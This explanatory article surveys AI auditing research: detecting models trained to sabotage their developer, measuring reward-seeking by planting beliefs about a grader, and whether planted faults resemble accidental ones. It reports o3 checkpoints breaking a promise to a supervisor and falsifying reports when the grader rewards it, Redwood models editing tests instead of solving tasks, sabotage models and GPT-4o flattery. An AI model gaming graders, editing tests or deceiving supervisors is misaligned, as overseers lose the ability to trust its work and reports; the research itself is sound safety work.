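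Anthropic's test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), used three models trained to damage the company's own work and two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, a much better result than in the British test. Nobody had trained the faulty models to hide what they were doing, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

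The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three faulty models. It produced about 2,100 test conversations, and its scores for individual conversations almost always flagged the bad behaviour. But its summaries and average scores obscured this evidence with many milder oddities, which the harmless models also showed. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Anyone using an automated auditor should therefore read those conversations as well as its summary.

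### Measuring reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs

A model can behave well throughout training because it has learned to satisfy the grader, the program or model that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behaviour looks the same as if it had the intended goal. Researchers resolved a similar ambiguity in CoinRun by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took a similar approach by changing the model's beliefs about the grader.

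The researchers trained models on synthetic documents so that the grader's preferences became part of what the models had learned. They did not describe the preferences in the prompt because capable models may recognise this as a test. In one trial with the preferences in the prompt, a model said that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Changing only the belief about the grader was not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotes and the developer prefers single ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

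gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the developer prefers them

If the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the developer has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap near zero.

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, and point out that the original model already favoured the grader and that training had moved it towards users. This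 is plausible, but it also means that the change in a gap from one version of a model to another is more informative than the gap in a single version.

They then examined four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew on average during training. Gaps between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

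Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

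The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often when it believed that the grader rewards finished tasks as it did without any of the documents. The opposite belief changed its behavior much more, making it keep the promise nearly every time. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. In a second test, in which the model could falsify reports, the gap between the two beliefs was also small early in training and large later.

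The method also worked on two models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research had trained both with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and they had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss-120b model had become more strongly reward-seeking than the Kimi model.

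A large gap is good evidence that a belief about the grader affects what the model does on that kind of task. It doesn't show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the researchers' definition covers both. It also doesn't show that the o3 model OpenAI released behaves this way, because these checkpoints had no safety training. The finding that reward-seeking increases during training comes from a single training run.

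A small gap is harder to interpret. The model may not seek reward, or it may have failed to recall the documents while working. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before the results were reliable, and recall stayed low on some tasks. A developer who tries the method on a new model and finds no gap therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't seek reward.

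### Whether planted faults resemble accidental ones

Planted faults are probably too easy to find. Researchers usually add them with a short, narrow round of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained this way and showed that the training leaves marks in their internal activity. An AI agent could work out what the training was about much better by comparing the activity before and after it than by asking questions. An accidental fault usually arises during months of training that change thousands of other things, so the same comparison would reveal far less.

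Other differences make planted faults harder to find. Researchers often train their models not to reveal the fault, but nobody trained GPT-4o to hide its flattery. Taylor and colleagues add that directly trained faults may be harder to detect than accidental ones because the model doesn't need to reason about them in writing. The late o3 checkpoint, by contrast, sometimes wrote that it would break its promise because the grader would reward this.

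*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that the results of inspecting model organisms, the researchers' term for models with a planted fault, depend strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained. It proposes checking that a model's internal activity and written reasoning still look natural after the fault is planted. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be unusually easy to audit, so they test every tool on models with several kinds of training.

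This approach is sensible, but any estimate of undiscovered faults must be uncertain. Using the AuditBench average for the easiest group of models, the company with 12 known faults would estimate a total of about 23. The average for the hardest group would give about 54, even though both groups have the same 14 planted behaviours.

A more realistic test would plant the cause and let the behaviour develop. Redwood's models come close to this, because they learned to edit the tests without being shown how, from a reward that accepted any passing solution. A coding agent might learn the same thing by accident. But researchers can't be sure in advance what such a model will learn, so they have to investigate the model themselves before they can grade the auditors' answers.

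Companies could also reuse accidental faults they already know about, as OpenAI did when it tested its simulation method on GPT-5.1 and found the calculator hacking. A blind version would give an old model to investigators who had never heard of its fault. These faults are realistic, but people have already found all of them, so the success rate would probably overstate how often investigators find accidental faults in general.
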